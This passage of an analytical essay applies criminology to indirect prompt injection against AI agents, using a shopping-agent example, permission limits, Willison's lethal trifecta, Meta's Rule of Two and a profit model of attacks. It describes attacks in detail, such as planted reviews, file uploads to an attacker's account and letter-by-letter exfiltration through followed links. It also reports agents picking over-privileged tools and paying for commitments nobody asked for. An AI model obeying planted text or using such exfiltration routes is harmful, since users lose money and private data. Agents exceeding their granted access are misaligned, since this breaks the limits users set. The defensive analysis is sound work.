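An American prosecutor would probably look first to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Several of its offences require the offender to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared this test to a gate that is either up or down, meaning that a person either may enter an area of a computer system or may not. In a student article, *Ignore Prior Instructions*, Khanna argues that indirect prompt injection falls into a gap in the Act because the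 attacker writes on a page they are free to edit and the agent enters its user's mailbox with the user's permission, so nobody enters an area that is closed to them.

Another clause, which fits some attacks better, covers anyone who knowingly transmits a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causes damage. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) explains that damage includes any impairment to the integrity or availability of data. Text that makes an agent delete its user's files would seem to qualify. A sentence is surely information, though Khanna questions whether ordinary language counts as any of the four listed things. His point about causation is stronger, because the agent chooses an action after reading the text. A prosecutor could reply that the attacker wrote the text to produce that choice. Copying the woman's mail to a stranger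 would be harder to prosecute under this clause, since her messages would remain intact and available.

Where the attacker takes money, fraud law may be simpler to apply. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), which considers older kinds of attack on AI systems, expects prosecutors to add wire fraud charges. Wire fraud covers schemes to obtain money by deception through electronic communications, and does not require unauthorised access to a computer. The false licence looks much like an ordinary online scam, particularly as the site offered it to people as well as agents. The law is still unsettled, however, and *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) calls the use of the hacking statute against attacks on AI "a significant open question".

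Khanna wants Congress to close the gap by redefining unauthorised access. If Nagin is right, this would deter few attackers unless investigators could also find them. The Connecticut judge could act without a statute about AI because he already knew who had submitted the filing. Khanna also proposes making companies that deploy agents legally responsible for taking reasonable precautions. He cites a 2003 settlement between American regulators and the clothing company Guess over its failure to protect customers from SQL injection. A company is easier to find than an anonymous attacker, so the threat of punishment would be more credible, but it would affect defences rather than the attacker's own risk.

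### Whether an attacker can see a guardian

Deterrence depends on what offenders perceive, and criminologists have tested this on computer intruders. Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, set up computers at a large American university solely to attract attacks. Each computer rejected a certain number of password guesses and then let the intruder in. Some, chosen at random, displayed a warning that unauthorised use could bring criminal penalties and that the institution monitored and recorded activity.

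The researchers observed 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers in one experiment and 3,768 on 502 in another. The warning significantly shortened intruders' visits, but it did not make them leave at once or return less often. It shortened return visits less on computers with more bandwidth, perhaps because intruders had more use for those computers.

*The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Wilson, Maimon and colleagues, 2015) tested a shorter notice, saying only that the system was under continuous surveillance, on a new set of computers. Intruders who saw it were less likely to type commands during longer first visits, which the researchers considered "modest support" for deterrence. *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers* (Testa et al.) reports that a warning influenced intruders using ordinary accounts but not those with administrative ones.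 CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that rates crime prevention programmes, reviewed all three studies and rated warning banners "Ineffective". It found no significant overall effect on whether intruders typed commands or came back, and only a small effect on the length of their visits.

In a related study on a Chinese university network, *System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages* (2017), Howell, Maimon and colleagues analysed 478 attacks in which intruders saw a moral appeal, a legal threat, a vague threat or no message. The results did not support their hypothesis that threats would make intruders check sooner whether anyone was watching. Some intruders may not have been able to read the warnings. The paper also describes earlier work by Hattie Jones with the same data, in which the moral appeal reduced intruders' activity while both threats increased it.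 There appears to have been no further replication since 2017.

These intruders had a good opportunity to notice a guardian. Maimon describes them as people "sitting in front of a computer" (Roberts, 2014, *Warning computer hackers shortens their intrusion*), and the warning was on their screens, but the effect was still small. Someone who posts a hostile kettle review is not there when an agent reads it. If a monitor blocks the attack, the attacker sees only that no money or mail arrived, which also happens when no agent visits the page. An attacker who runs the whole site might find the agent's visit in the server's logs, but would still have to guess why the attack failed.

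A guardian can also become visible at other moments. A marketplace can warn people as they submit a review, and a developer can suspend an account being used to practise attacks. News of removed sites or court cases may reach attackers later. The banner experiments suggest that such warnings would have modest effects at best.

### Site owners who want to keep bots away

Site owners who plant text to confuse or detect crawlers see the bots as trespassers. Security professionals also plant text for defence. *Prompt Injections for Defense* (Schneier, 2026) describes an experiment in which the company Tracebit put text beside passwords and keys stored on Amazon's cloud service. The text contained a request that AI models refuse, which was often enough to make a hostile hacking agent shut down. A blanket ban on text addressed to agents would also prohibit this defence.

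Richard Wortley's argument that situations can create criminal motives helps explain why threats are poorly suited to these people. He argues that a setting can prompt people to offend, put them under social pressure, make the act seem permissible, or provoke them. Heavy-handed controls can also provoke people. His critique led Cornish and Clarke to add reducing provocations to the list of techniques that Evidence-Based Policing reprints, which also includes removing excuses.

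Site owners who plant hidden text for AI agents may be provoked by crawlers that copy pages in bulk and ignore robots.txt, and their excuse is that polite requests have failed. Agent developers can weaken both the provocation and the excuse by making their agents respect robots.txt, which would give owners less reason to use hidden text. If agents also identified themselves when they requested a page, owners would not need trick instructions to find out whether a visitor was human. A shop could then admit shopping agents and refuse scrapers. This would benefit the shop too, because text it plants against scrapers may currently disrupt a customer's agent.

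Published rules can remove excuses both for people who use agents and for people who write what agents read. Ife and colleagues compare a website's terms to signs in a public place, which encourage good behaviour, at least among real users. A shop might state that agents may read prices and place orders but may not copy the catalogue. Marketplaces, employers and courts could say whether documents may contain text meant for AI systems. Bush and Gray note that Connecticut's 2026 rules on AI in court focused on checking AI output for problems such as invented citations, while the litigant had manipulated the input. An explicit rule would have made it harder to present hidden text as an audit.

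Asking agents to identify themselves also creates an opportunity for attackers. A hostile site could show planted text only to visitors that identify themselves as agents, and a harmless page to everyone else, including human moderators. Developers could catch this by visiting some pages again without identifying the agent and comparing the results. But they would then be using disguised bots, which is one of the practices site owners were complaining about.

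## Reducing the reward by limiting what an agent holds

Investigators are unlikely to catch most people who plant hostile text for agents, but some may stop if a successful attack gains them little. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing lists several ways to reduce an offender's reward. Owners can remove the target, as drivers do by taking detachable car radios with them, or conceal it, as security firms do by leaving bullion trucks unmarked. They can also stop a thief from benefiting from what he takes.

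### Exact fares and ink tags

Robberies and assaults of American bus drivers increased fivefold between 1963 and 1968, according to *Robbery and Assault of Bus Drivers*. Drivers carried cash to give change, so a robber could count on finding some. In May 1968 a robber shot a driver in Washington, and someone murdered another driver there eight days later. The city's buses soon stopped giving change. Passengers had to put the exact fare into a locked box, and anyone who overpaid received scrip, a voucher they could redeem later.

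New York's buses began requiring exact fares in August 1969, so drivers no longer needed to carry change. Chaiken, Lawless and Stevenson (1974), in *The Impact of Police Activity on Crime*, report that bus robberies there had risen from almost none in early 1968 to 67 a month just before the change, and never exceeded seven a month afterwards. They also cite a study of 15 cities in which monthly bus robberies were 98 per cent lower on average after exact fares were introduced. The cities acted during a crime wave that might have subsided anyway, and the study followed them for only four to nine months. Even so, such a large fall in so many cities is hard to explain unless removing the cash contributed to it. These figures cover only bus robberies, so they don't show whether the robbers moved to other targets.

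This cost passengers small change. *Crime on the Bus* notes that few of them used scrip because redeeming it was such a hassle. Drivers still faced assaults, since a passenger who hits a driver in anger isn't trying to steal money.

Ink tags let shops keep clothes on display but make them worthless to a thief, because the tag stains the garment when forced off. *Reducing the rewards of shoplifting* (DiLonardo and Clarke, 1996) studied an American chain of women's clothing shops that replaced electronic alarm tags with ink tags in four branches. Missing stock fell from 4.5 to 2.4 per cent of sales within a year. These branches had unusually high losses to begin with, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal. The figures also include staff theft and bookkeeping errors. In 14 new branches that opened with ink tags, losses were 1.49 per cent of sales, compared with 1.74 per cent across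 the chain. After five years the tags seemed to work slightly less well, possibly because shoplifters had learned to defeat them.

Ink tags carry a printed warning, so a shoplifter knows in advance that a stolen garment will be useless. An attacker who writes a hostile kettle review gets no such warning about the limits on a particular shopper's agent. A limit that a developer applies to every user by default is more like an ink tag, because attackers can read about it and know that it affects nearly everyone. An optional setting may protect the people who choose it just as well, but it gives attackers less reason to stop trying.

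### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, a person or program gets only the access that its job requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces this ideal to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975. Companies settled for granting access by job role because nobody could reissue an employee's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text that software can read, so a system can work out the necessary permissions when it assigns the work. If the system issues only the credentials for that task, text planted by an attacker cannot make the agent misuse any others.

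To buy the kettle, the woman's agent needs her delivery address and a way to pay one shop up to £40. It currently has her card and her whole mailbox. The limits in the table would bring its access closer to what it needs, but each has a drawback.

| Limit | What the attacker can no longer obtain | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Access to other services, or to anything after the credential expires | Recurring tasks that run unattended |
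| Logged-out browsing | Mail, order history, saved cards and anything else behind a login | Member prices, saved details and order tracking |
| Read-only access | Messages, deletions or changes made in the user's name | Replies to sellers and other actions on her behalf |
| Separate accounts | The contents of her main mailbox or bank account | Convenience, and help that depends on her older messages |
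| Spending cap | Any sum above the cap | Larger purchases without her involvement |
| Single-merchant payment token | Purchases from any other shop | The chance to switch to a cheaper shop partway through |
| Delayed or reversible transactions | Payments that she notices and cancels in time | Speed, which matters when stock is low |

Browsing logged out during the first half of the job leaves an attacker much less to gain and barely limits the agent, since comparing kettles does not require an account. OpenAI's Atlas browser has a logged-out mode. The woman would have to sign in, or pay as a guest, only once the agent had found a kettle.

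An agent with read-only access to her mailbox can't send mail, but if it can open web addresses, it may still be able to leak the password reset messages she receives. Giving it access only to a separate address that she uses for shopping would be safer, because her bank would not send anything there.

A payment token is a substitute for a card number that works only under set conditions, such as at one shop. A thief who copies it can't use it outside those conditions. Visa and Mastercard both announced tokens for AI agents in April 2025, and Visa's plans included spending limits set by the cardholder. The protection from a single-shop token depends on who picks the shop. If the cardholder picks it, the seller of the false $3 licence that Zscaler found could not charge the token. If the agent picks it, planted text could lead the agent to the attacker's shop, and the token would work there.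 A spending limit would not help much either, because almost any limit would allow a $3 charge.

Delaying a payment helps only if someone looks at it before it goes through. Attackers can also ask for payment that nobody can reverse. The false licence, for example, was on sale for cryptocurrency as well as by card. Delaying payments also can't recover a private email that the agent has already sent to a stranger.

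OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, describes how to issue narrow credentials. A request first creates a token that identifies the user, the running agent and the permitted task. Software then exchanges this token for a short-lived credential that covers a particular resource and action, and keeps the credential out of the model's context window. Planted text therefore cannot make the model reveal the credential, because the model never receives it. The service being accessed also makes its own check. Stopping the agent does not cancel credentials it has already obtained, so OpenAI advises companies to make sure they can revoke those separately.

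An agent can obey limits on amounts and recipients and still make a payment that isn't part of its task. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The supplier is approved and the price is under the limit, so the agent could pay. But renewing the subscription means entering a contract, which nobody asked it to do. An attacker could exploit this by planting a reminder about a lapsing subscription. OpenAI recommends separate approval for new commitments, as well as a limit on each payment.

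Most software runs with far more access than it needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis, which found that cloud accounts used only 1 per cent of their permissions, and a study that found excessive permissions in 99.8 per cent of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows. Excess access tends to persist because people seldom use it and so have little reason to notice it.

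Agents do not reliably choose the less privileged of two tools when it would suffice. The same paper cites tests on 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a tool with more privileges than necessary over 30 per cent of the time. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) studies this behaviour in simulation, including cases where an agent switches to a more powerful tool after a temporary failure. Additional training reduced the behaviour significantly, but removing the powerful tool is more dependable for a developer than training the agent not to use it.

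### The lethal trifecta

Some permissions are fairly harmless alone but dangerous in combination. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. The untrusted content supplies the attacker's instruction, and the outside connection carries the data away. If the agent lacks any one of the three, this kind of theft fails.

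The shopping agent has all of them. Its private data is in the mailbox, the reviews and incoming messages are untrusted, and it can send data out through email or web addresses. Willison generally considers the outgoing connection the easiest part to remove, but a shopping agent has to send the seller an address and a payment. It also has to read listings written by strangers. Removing its access to the mailbox is better, since it can choose and order a kettle without that access. The woman would then have to find the order confirmation herself.

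Developers who restrict the outgoing connection instead have to think of every route by which data could leave. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison describes a case from January 2026 involving Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that could by default contact only a short list of sites, including Anthropic's own servers. The security company PromptArmor showed that planted text could make the agent upload a user's files to the attacker's account on those servers.

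In July 2026, Willison reported another case, involving Anthropic's chat assistant. The assistant could open only web addresses that came from the user, its search tool or pages it had already visited. Ayush Paul built a site whose links let the assistant spell out information one letter at a time by choosing which to follow, and he extracted the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the assistant from following links on the pages it opens. OpenAI's Safe Url check has a similar weakness. Both cases suggest that private data is safest when the agent never has it.

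### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta concerns stolen data and does not cover stolen money. If the woman removed the mailbox but left the card, a planted review could still make the agent buy something she did not want. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October of that year, broadens the idea. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
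- C: the agent can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, for example by placing an order or deleting a file. Meta advises that an agent have no more than two of the three properties in one session. If a task requires all three, the agent should not work autonomously, and a person or another reliable check should approve its actions.

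The shopping agent breaks the rule, but it could be made to comply in several ways. Meta's example of a travel assistant keeps A and B and restricts C. The assistant reads the web and knows the traveller's details, but it asks before making a reservation or paying a deposit, and it cannot visit web addresses it has composed itself. A shopping agent with the same limits would find the kettle and wait for the woman's approval. An agent with A and C would browse logged out and fill a basket, leaving her to pay. An agent with B and C could place the order itself, but only for a kettle she had already chosen from a trusted shop, and it would read no reviews.

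She could also split the job between two sessions. A logged-out agent would read the reviews and return only a product number. A second agent, starting with an empty context window, would order that product with her card. The hostile review could influence which number came back, but its words would never reach the agent with the card. CaMeL similarly separates reading from acting within a single task.

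Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, called the rule the best practical advice then available and praised it for covering harms other than data theft. In a later comment under the name simonw (2025), he objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe. An agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do damage even if it has no access to private data. For example, a logged-out shopping agent that can post reviews might copy the planted text onto other products. Willison admitted that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

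Meta claims only that the rule prevents the most severe consequences of prompt injection. It acknowledges that an agent may still give a misleading answer and that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. Careless confirmation is a serious weakness because the rule relies mainly on human approval when a task requires all three properties. In Anthropic's experiment with paid developers, only about one in seven refused a clearly dangerous command. Even if the shopping agent asks just once, before it pays, the woman may see the word "kettle" and approve the payment.

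Many useful agents also need all three properties. Meta concedes that some popular uses will be hard to fit within the rule, such as an agent that runs in the background so that its user can do something else, where stopping to ask for approval would defeat the purpose. The rule makes a developer decide which property to restrict, or who will approve the agent's actions, but it does not remove this conflict.

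### How much access agents have in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 randomly sampled tool calls by agents that customers had built on its models. About 80 per cent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and 73 per cent appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 calls in the sample.

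These figures are moderately reassuring, but a Claude model made the classifications, often without seeing the customer's whole system. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls and e-commerce for a few per cent at most, so the results are weak evidence about shopping agents. A call that only reads a mailbox would presumably count as reversible, although nobody can take back what the agent then leaks. Having at least one safeguard is a weak standard, and a fifth of calls came from agents with no visible safeguard.

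People tend to give agents more freedom as tasks become harder and as they gain experience. People were involved in some way in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on complex ones. In Claude Code, new users let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. Anthropic points out that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they have not stopped supervising it. The data end in early 2026, before Claude Code made automatic approval the default, and the share of actions that people approve has probably fallen since.

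Consumer products combine fixed restrictions with measures that require the user's attention. OpenAI's agent asks users to confirm purchases. It also has a Watch Mode for sensitive sites such as banks, which pauses the agent if the user switches to another tab.

OpenAI introduced a much stricter option, Lockdown Mode, in 2026. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* explains that the mode restricts web browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off agent mode and Deep Research. On personal accounts, it also makes the shopping agent unavailable. Turning it on would therefore protect the woman's mailbox very well, but she could no longer use the agent to buy her kettle. She could turn the mode off for a single chat, which would then lack that protection. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes the mode as unnecessary for most users.

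Companies face the same trade-off. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, discusses granting permissions only when a task needs them and revoking them immediately afterwards. It warns that this would make agents less useful for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day. OpenAI says that employees may switch to tools with less oversight if controls get in their way. A strict limit can then increase total risk, even if it works perfectly on the official agent.

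### Rewards that permissions do not touch

Narrower permissions will not help against attackers who want something the agent produces in its ordinary work, such as a recommendation. OpenAI gives the example of an apartment listing with planted text that makes an agent recommend it regardless of the user's preferences. The agent needs no password to do this, and the landlord may gain a tenant. Similarly, if a kettle maker's planted review wins a £39 sale, the purchase is within the spending cap, and the woman may well approve it herself. Marketplaces can punish such a seller, and an agent can compare several independent sources.

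A false summary can be valuable to an attacker because the person who reads it can do things the agent can't. If an assistant that can't send money describes a fraudulent invoice as genuine, its user may pay it. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode does not prevent this, and the company acknowledges that instructions hidden in an uploaded file could still produce an incorrect answer.

Pranksters want a reaction. In January 2024, the delivery company DPD switched off its customer service chatbot after customers found they could make it swear, according to an *Economist* article that Willison quotes. Those customers typed their instructions directly, but whoever planted a request for a poem about corn presumably wanted the same kind of amusement. Defenders can deny this reward too, though not with a spending cap. DiLonardo and Clarke mention a cleaning programme on the New York subway that kept graffiti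 writers from seeing their work on display. Similarly, if a model ignores the request or a site quickly deletes it, the prankster has nothing to show anyone.

States that gather intelligence may be the hardest attackers to discourage by reducing rewards, because an intelligence service that wants a particular diplomat's correspondence does not value it in money. Removing the target still works, since an agent cannot hand over letters it cannot open, however skilled or well funded the attacker is. But the diplomat probably wanted an assistant to read those letters. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, recommends Lockdown Mode for people who face elevated risks because of who they are, what they work on or the data they handle. Lockdown Mode removes live browsing and agent mode, which may be a reasonable trade-off for them.

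## How the three levers combine in an attacker's calculation

A fraudster, unlike an intelligence service, wants something with a price, so the levers of effort, risk and reward can be compared by how much each reduces his profit. The usual starting point is the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968. It assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, criminals have the same basic motives as other people but different costs and benefits.

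Becker averages over two outcomes, being punished and getting away with it. Suppose the offence brings in Y, the chance of punishment is q, and the punishment costs the offender the equivalent of S dollars. If U(x) is how much he values having x dollars, the offence is worth

q × U(Y − S) + (1 − q) × U(Y)

An offender who is indifferent to risk would as soon have $50 for certain as a one-in-ten chance of $500. For him, value is proportional to money, and the expression reduces to Y − q × S. Someone who plants text for agents earns Y by succeeding with some of the agents that read it, minus the cost of preparing the attack. This gives

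Expected gain = N × p × r − C − q × S

where N is the number of agents reached, p the success rate, r what the attacker keeps from each success, and C the cost of preparation. Training and isolation lower p or raise C, the threat of punishment works through q and S, and limits on what an agent holds lower r.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an attacker reaches 10,000 agents, succeeds with 1 per cent of them and keeps $50 from each success. Preparation costs $300, and there is a 0.1 per cent chance of a punishment worth $50,000. The campaign brings in $5,000, and after subtracting $300 for preparation and $50 for the risk of punishment, the expected gain is $4,650. The $300 would cover two months of the cheapest tools Proofpoint saw advertised. The 1 per cent success rate is within the range of 0.6 to 4.2 per cent that Khodayari and colleagues measured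 for different classes of model, though only on summaries.

| Change | Expected gain | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4,650 | 0.07% |
| Chance of punishment doubles to 0.2% | $4,600 | 0.08% |
| Preparation cost doubles to $600 | $4,350 | 0.13% |
| Success rate halves to 0.5% | $2,150 | 0.07% |
| A cap limits each success to $2 | −$150 | 1.75% |

The comparison exaggerates the cap's advantage because the cap cuts the reward 25-fold, while the other measures change the success rate or the preparation cost only twofold. Cutting the success rate 25-fold would also leave the attacker with a $150 loss, and raising the preparation cost 25-fold would cause a larger loss.

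An extra $300 of preparation matters less to the attacker as the campaign grows. If the text reaches a million agents, it brings in $500,000, and the $300 takes away 0.06 per cent of that. The $2 cap still takes away 96 per cent, because it applies to every agent reached, while the attacker pays for the preparation only once.

Punishment does little in this example because it is so unlikely. The chance of punishment would have to rise from 0.1 to 9.4 per cent to remove the profit. Removing the planted text quickly is more promising, because it reduces N. This campaign breaks even at 700 agents, so the attacker loses money if the marketplace deletes the review before it reaches that many, even if nobody finds out who wrote it.

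### When a cap works

A $2 cap has to cover nearly every agent to make the campaign unprofitable. If agents without the cap can still lose $50, the campaign stays profitable until about 97 per cent of agents have it. If the cap were an optional setting that half of users switched on, it would protect those users, but the attacker would still gain $2,250.

The cap also has to limit an agent's total spending, because if it applies only to each payment, planted text could make the agent pay $2 twenty-five times. An attacker can still make up for a low reward by reaching more agents, since the capped campaign becomes profitable again above 17,500 agents.

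A $2 limit would stop the woman from buying a kettle, and a more practical limit of $40 would leave the attacker with $3,650. But r is what the attacker keeps, which can be much less than the agent pays. Herley (2016) explains in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. Thieves therefore recruit money mules, who receive the stolen money and send it on by an irreversible method. A mule is useful only once or twice before transfers start to bounce, so recruiting mules limits the business more than stealing passwords does. If banks reversed 96 per cent of the fraudulent payments in the example, the average reward would fall to $2, and the woman could still buy her kettle. Reversal would not work for cryptocurrency payments or stolen information.

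Hardening the model and lowering the reward reinforce each other, because the formula multiplies p by r. OpenAI measured a success rate of 0.21 per cent per attempt against GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, with the invented figures for the other terms unchanged, the attacker would still gain $700. With the $2 cap as well, the attacker would lose $308 and would need more than 83,000 agents to break even. A developer can therefore make a campaign unprofitable even if attackers still sometimes fool the model and take up to the capped amount.

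### One rich target

The calculation changes when an attacker wants something from a single organisation. Suppose a company's agent can read documents worth $100,000 to a competitor. The attacker spends $3,000 researching the company and writing a convincing email, which has a 10 per cent chance of working. If the expected cost of punishment is still $50, the expected gain is 0.1 × $100,000 − $3,000 − $50, or $6,950.

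Doubling the preparation cost removes 43 per cent of the gain from a single-target attack, compared with about 6 per cent in the mass campaign, because the attacker can't spread the cost over many targets. Isolation that cuts the success rate to 1 per cent leaves the attacker with a loss of $2,050. A spending cap has no effect because the attacker wants documents rather than money.

Even strong isolation can fail to discourage an attacker if the target is valuable enough. If the documents were worth $10 million, the attacker could expect to gain $6,950 with a success rate of only 0.1 per cent. Expected gains are averages, however. At a 10 per cent success rate, an attacker loses the $3,000 in nine attempts out of ten, so one without much money might not be able to keep trying.

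Few targets justify this much work. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an earlier paper by Herley, argues that attacking targets individually is profitable only when value is concentrated in a few of them and the attacker can see which ones. Finding those targets can cost more than attacking them. In Herley's example, one person in 10,000 would be profitable to attack and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, so the attacker must find a visible feature that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. For comparison, he cites figures showing that mammograms, after decades of research, flag women with cancer about 14.5 times as often as women without it.

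This protects the woman from a carefully researched email, since nothing about her suggests that her mailbox is worth the effort. It protects her less from a planted review, because the reviewer doesn't have to choose targets. Agents come to the page by themselves, and reaching one more takes no extra work.

### Why most weak targets escape harm

Most people who use the internet ignore much security advice and come to no harm. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) tries to explain why. It cites a survey in which 90 per cent of people reused passwords across accounts and about a fifth had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet estimates put the share of users whose accounts were hijacked each year below 5 per cent.

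An attacker who targets a crowd has to choose one method and pay for the attempts that fail, so the outcome depends on how well the crowd resists on average. The saying that security is only as strong as its weakest link fits an attacker determined to rob one particular person, but there are far too few attackers for everyone to have one.

Their best example is a bank account containing $100, with the owner's dog's name as the password. Suppose that 1 per cent of people choose such a password, that a program can discover the dog's name for 1 per cent of people, and that it can discover the bank username for 1 per cent. If these are independent, the attacker gets into one account for every million people attacked. An attack this simple would attract competitors. If 100 attackers try it, they all get into the same account, and each can expect $1 from a million attempts. Someone who already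 knew which account it was could rob it easily, but searching for it is a waste of money.

The same thing can happen with agents. In the mass campaign, suppose that only 5 per cent of the 10,000 agents can pay without asking their users, and that the text works on 1 per cent of those. The campaign now brings in $250, which is $100 less than it costs. Those 500 agents are as easy to fool as before, but they escape because there are too few of them to make the attack profitable. This may partly explain why so few losses have been confirmed so far. If so, the small number does not prove that defences are good, and attacks could become profitable as more people let their agents spend money unsupervised.

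Variety protects agents less than it protects password users. Florêncio and Herley conclude that bad password habits are fairly safe as long as people have different ones, because no single attack then works on enough of them. But millions of agents may run the same model and share its weaknesses, and Dziemian and colleagues found that texts that beat the model hardest to attack often worked on the others too. Agents differ more in what they can do, because their users give them different tools and permissions. An attacker whose text fools most agents may therefore still find that few have anything to steal.

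### What cheaper AI does to the cost of attacking

Attackers can use AI to write planted text, practise on simulated agents and research their targets. Roodman and Bye (2026) report for the research group Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

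If the mass campaign's $300 preparation cost were spent entirely on AI, a 13-fold fall would reduce it to $23. The gain would rise only from $4,650 to about $4,927, because preparation was already a small expense. Campaigns that were just short of profitable would change more. With the $2 cap, the $150 loss would become a gain of about $127, and the attack on the isolated company agent would go from losing $2,050 to gaining about $719. A defence that works mainly by making attacks laborious therefore gets weaker over time, and a cap may need to be tighter than today's costs suggest.

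This is close to the worst case, because domain names, marketplace accounts and money mules do not get cheaper when AI does. If AI made up only $100 of the $300, the capped campaign would still lose about $58. AI costs also fall at very different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. It also finds that running the most advanced models has become more expensive each year, so an attacker who needs the latest model to beat the latest defences may save nothing. Lower prices also let developers search for weaknesses more thoroughly, which helps them more with weaknesses they can fix for good than with those they can only watch for.

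Evidence of the effect on victims is limited. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* reports polls from June and September 2026 that found no detectable increase in the share of American adults affected. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a database of published reports of attacks that used AI, contains 80 reports from 2025 and 177 from 2026 up to 17 November. These findings are compatible because a few hundred attacks would not show up in a national poll, and some of the rise in reports may come from greater interest in the subject. Neither source measures attacks on agents specifically.

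### Attackers who do not calculate

Few people who plant a hostile review multiply N by p by r first. Becker says that his approach does not assume perfect knowledge or "lightning-fast calculation", and Florêncio and Herley suggest it may work without them because attackers repeat and copy methods that make money and abandon those that don't. The formula could then predict which campaigns last, even if no attacker reasons this way.

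This kind of selection is weak when an attack takes almost no effort to continue. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the pages where they had found planted text. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66 per cent already contained planted text in that copy. People apparently leave such text in place whether or not it works.

Attackers also act on the success rate they expect. In the example, an attacker who expects 5 per cent when the true rate is 0.05 per cent anticipates a gain of $24,650 but loses $100. The loss is too small to ruin anyone, and newcomers can keep making the same mistake. Attackers who don't know about a cap will misjudge r in the same way.

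The formula treats a doubling of q and a doubling of S as equivalent, whereas Nagin found that certainty deters more than severity. Becker shows that his fuller formula is consistent with this finding if offenders enjoy risk. A 0.1 per cent chance of losing $50,000 and a 0.2 per cent chance of losing $25,000 have the same average cost, but an offender who enjoys risk prefers the first. Raising the chance of punishment therefore deters that offender more than raising the penalty by the same proportion. A simpler explanation is that many offenders give little thought to penalties that seem remote.

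Pranksters and site owners fighting scrapers aren't after money. Becker counts "psychic" income as part of the gain from an offence, so r could include the pleasure of making an agent write about corn. But unless someone measures that pleasure separately, r can be adjusted to fit any behaviour after the fact, and the formula predicts nothing. The formula is most useful for fraud, which accounts for little of the planted text that researchers have found.

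The attacker's formula leaves out defenders' costs. Becker adds up the harm from crime, the cost of catching offenders and the cost of punishing them, and looks for the policy that minimizes the total. This generally means tolerating some crime. In the mass campaign, the $2 cap saves 100 victims $48 each, or $4,800, which is 48 cents for each of the 10,000 users. If this were the only campaign, a user who would give up more than 48 cents to avoid the cap would be better off without it. Ten such campaigns a year would make the cap worth up to $4.80. A limit that prevents people from buying kettles would probably cost them more than that. Fraud detection at the bank may be a better investment, as Florêncio and Herley suggest for passwords, because it protects both careful and careless users, whichever method the attacker uses.

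## What evaluations show about crime displacement

In the mass campaign, the $2 cap saved 100 victims a total of $4,800. Society gains much less if the attacker then takes that money from somebody else. Sceptics of situational prevention have long argued that such displacement is inevitable, and that a better lock only sends the burglar next door. Researchers have looked for displacement in more than 100 evaluations of preventive measures, almost all aimed at crime in physical places.

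### Six ways for crime to move

When a preventive measure gets in the way, an offender can change any of the place, time, target, method or type of crime. The offender may also stop, and somebody else may take up the opportunity. The cases in the table come from CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, which covers research published up to March 2021.

| What changes | Why it might happen | Reported case |
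|---|---|---|
| Place | The offender knows of similar targets nearby | Offending continued close to areas with extra police patrols |
| Time | The measure works only at certain hours, or looks temporary | Offending shifted to other times when offenders thought foot patrols would not last |
| Target | Other targets lack the protection | Burglaries of businesses rose after a property-marking scheme for homes |
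| Method | The target has another weak point | Pirates changed tactics after an increase in guardianship at sea |
| Type of crime | Another offence meets the same need | Vehicle theft, robbery and bicycle theft rose after the introduction of devices against burglary |
| Offender | The opportunity remains open to other people | Port employees in Rotterdam became involved in cocaine trafficking after security measures at the port |

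Most of these cases are isolated. CREST found signs of displacement to other places in 28 studies, but to other targets or new offenders in only one study each. Many of the studies also had designs too weak to show that the preventive measure caused the change.

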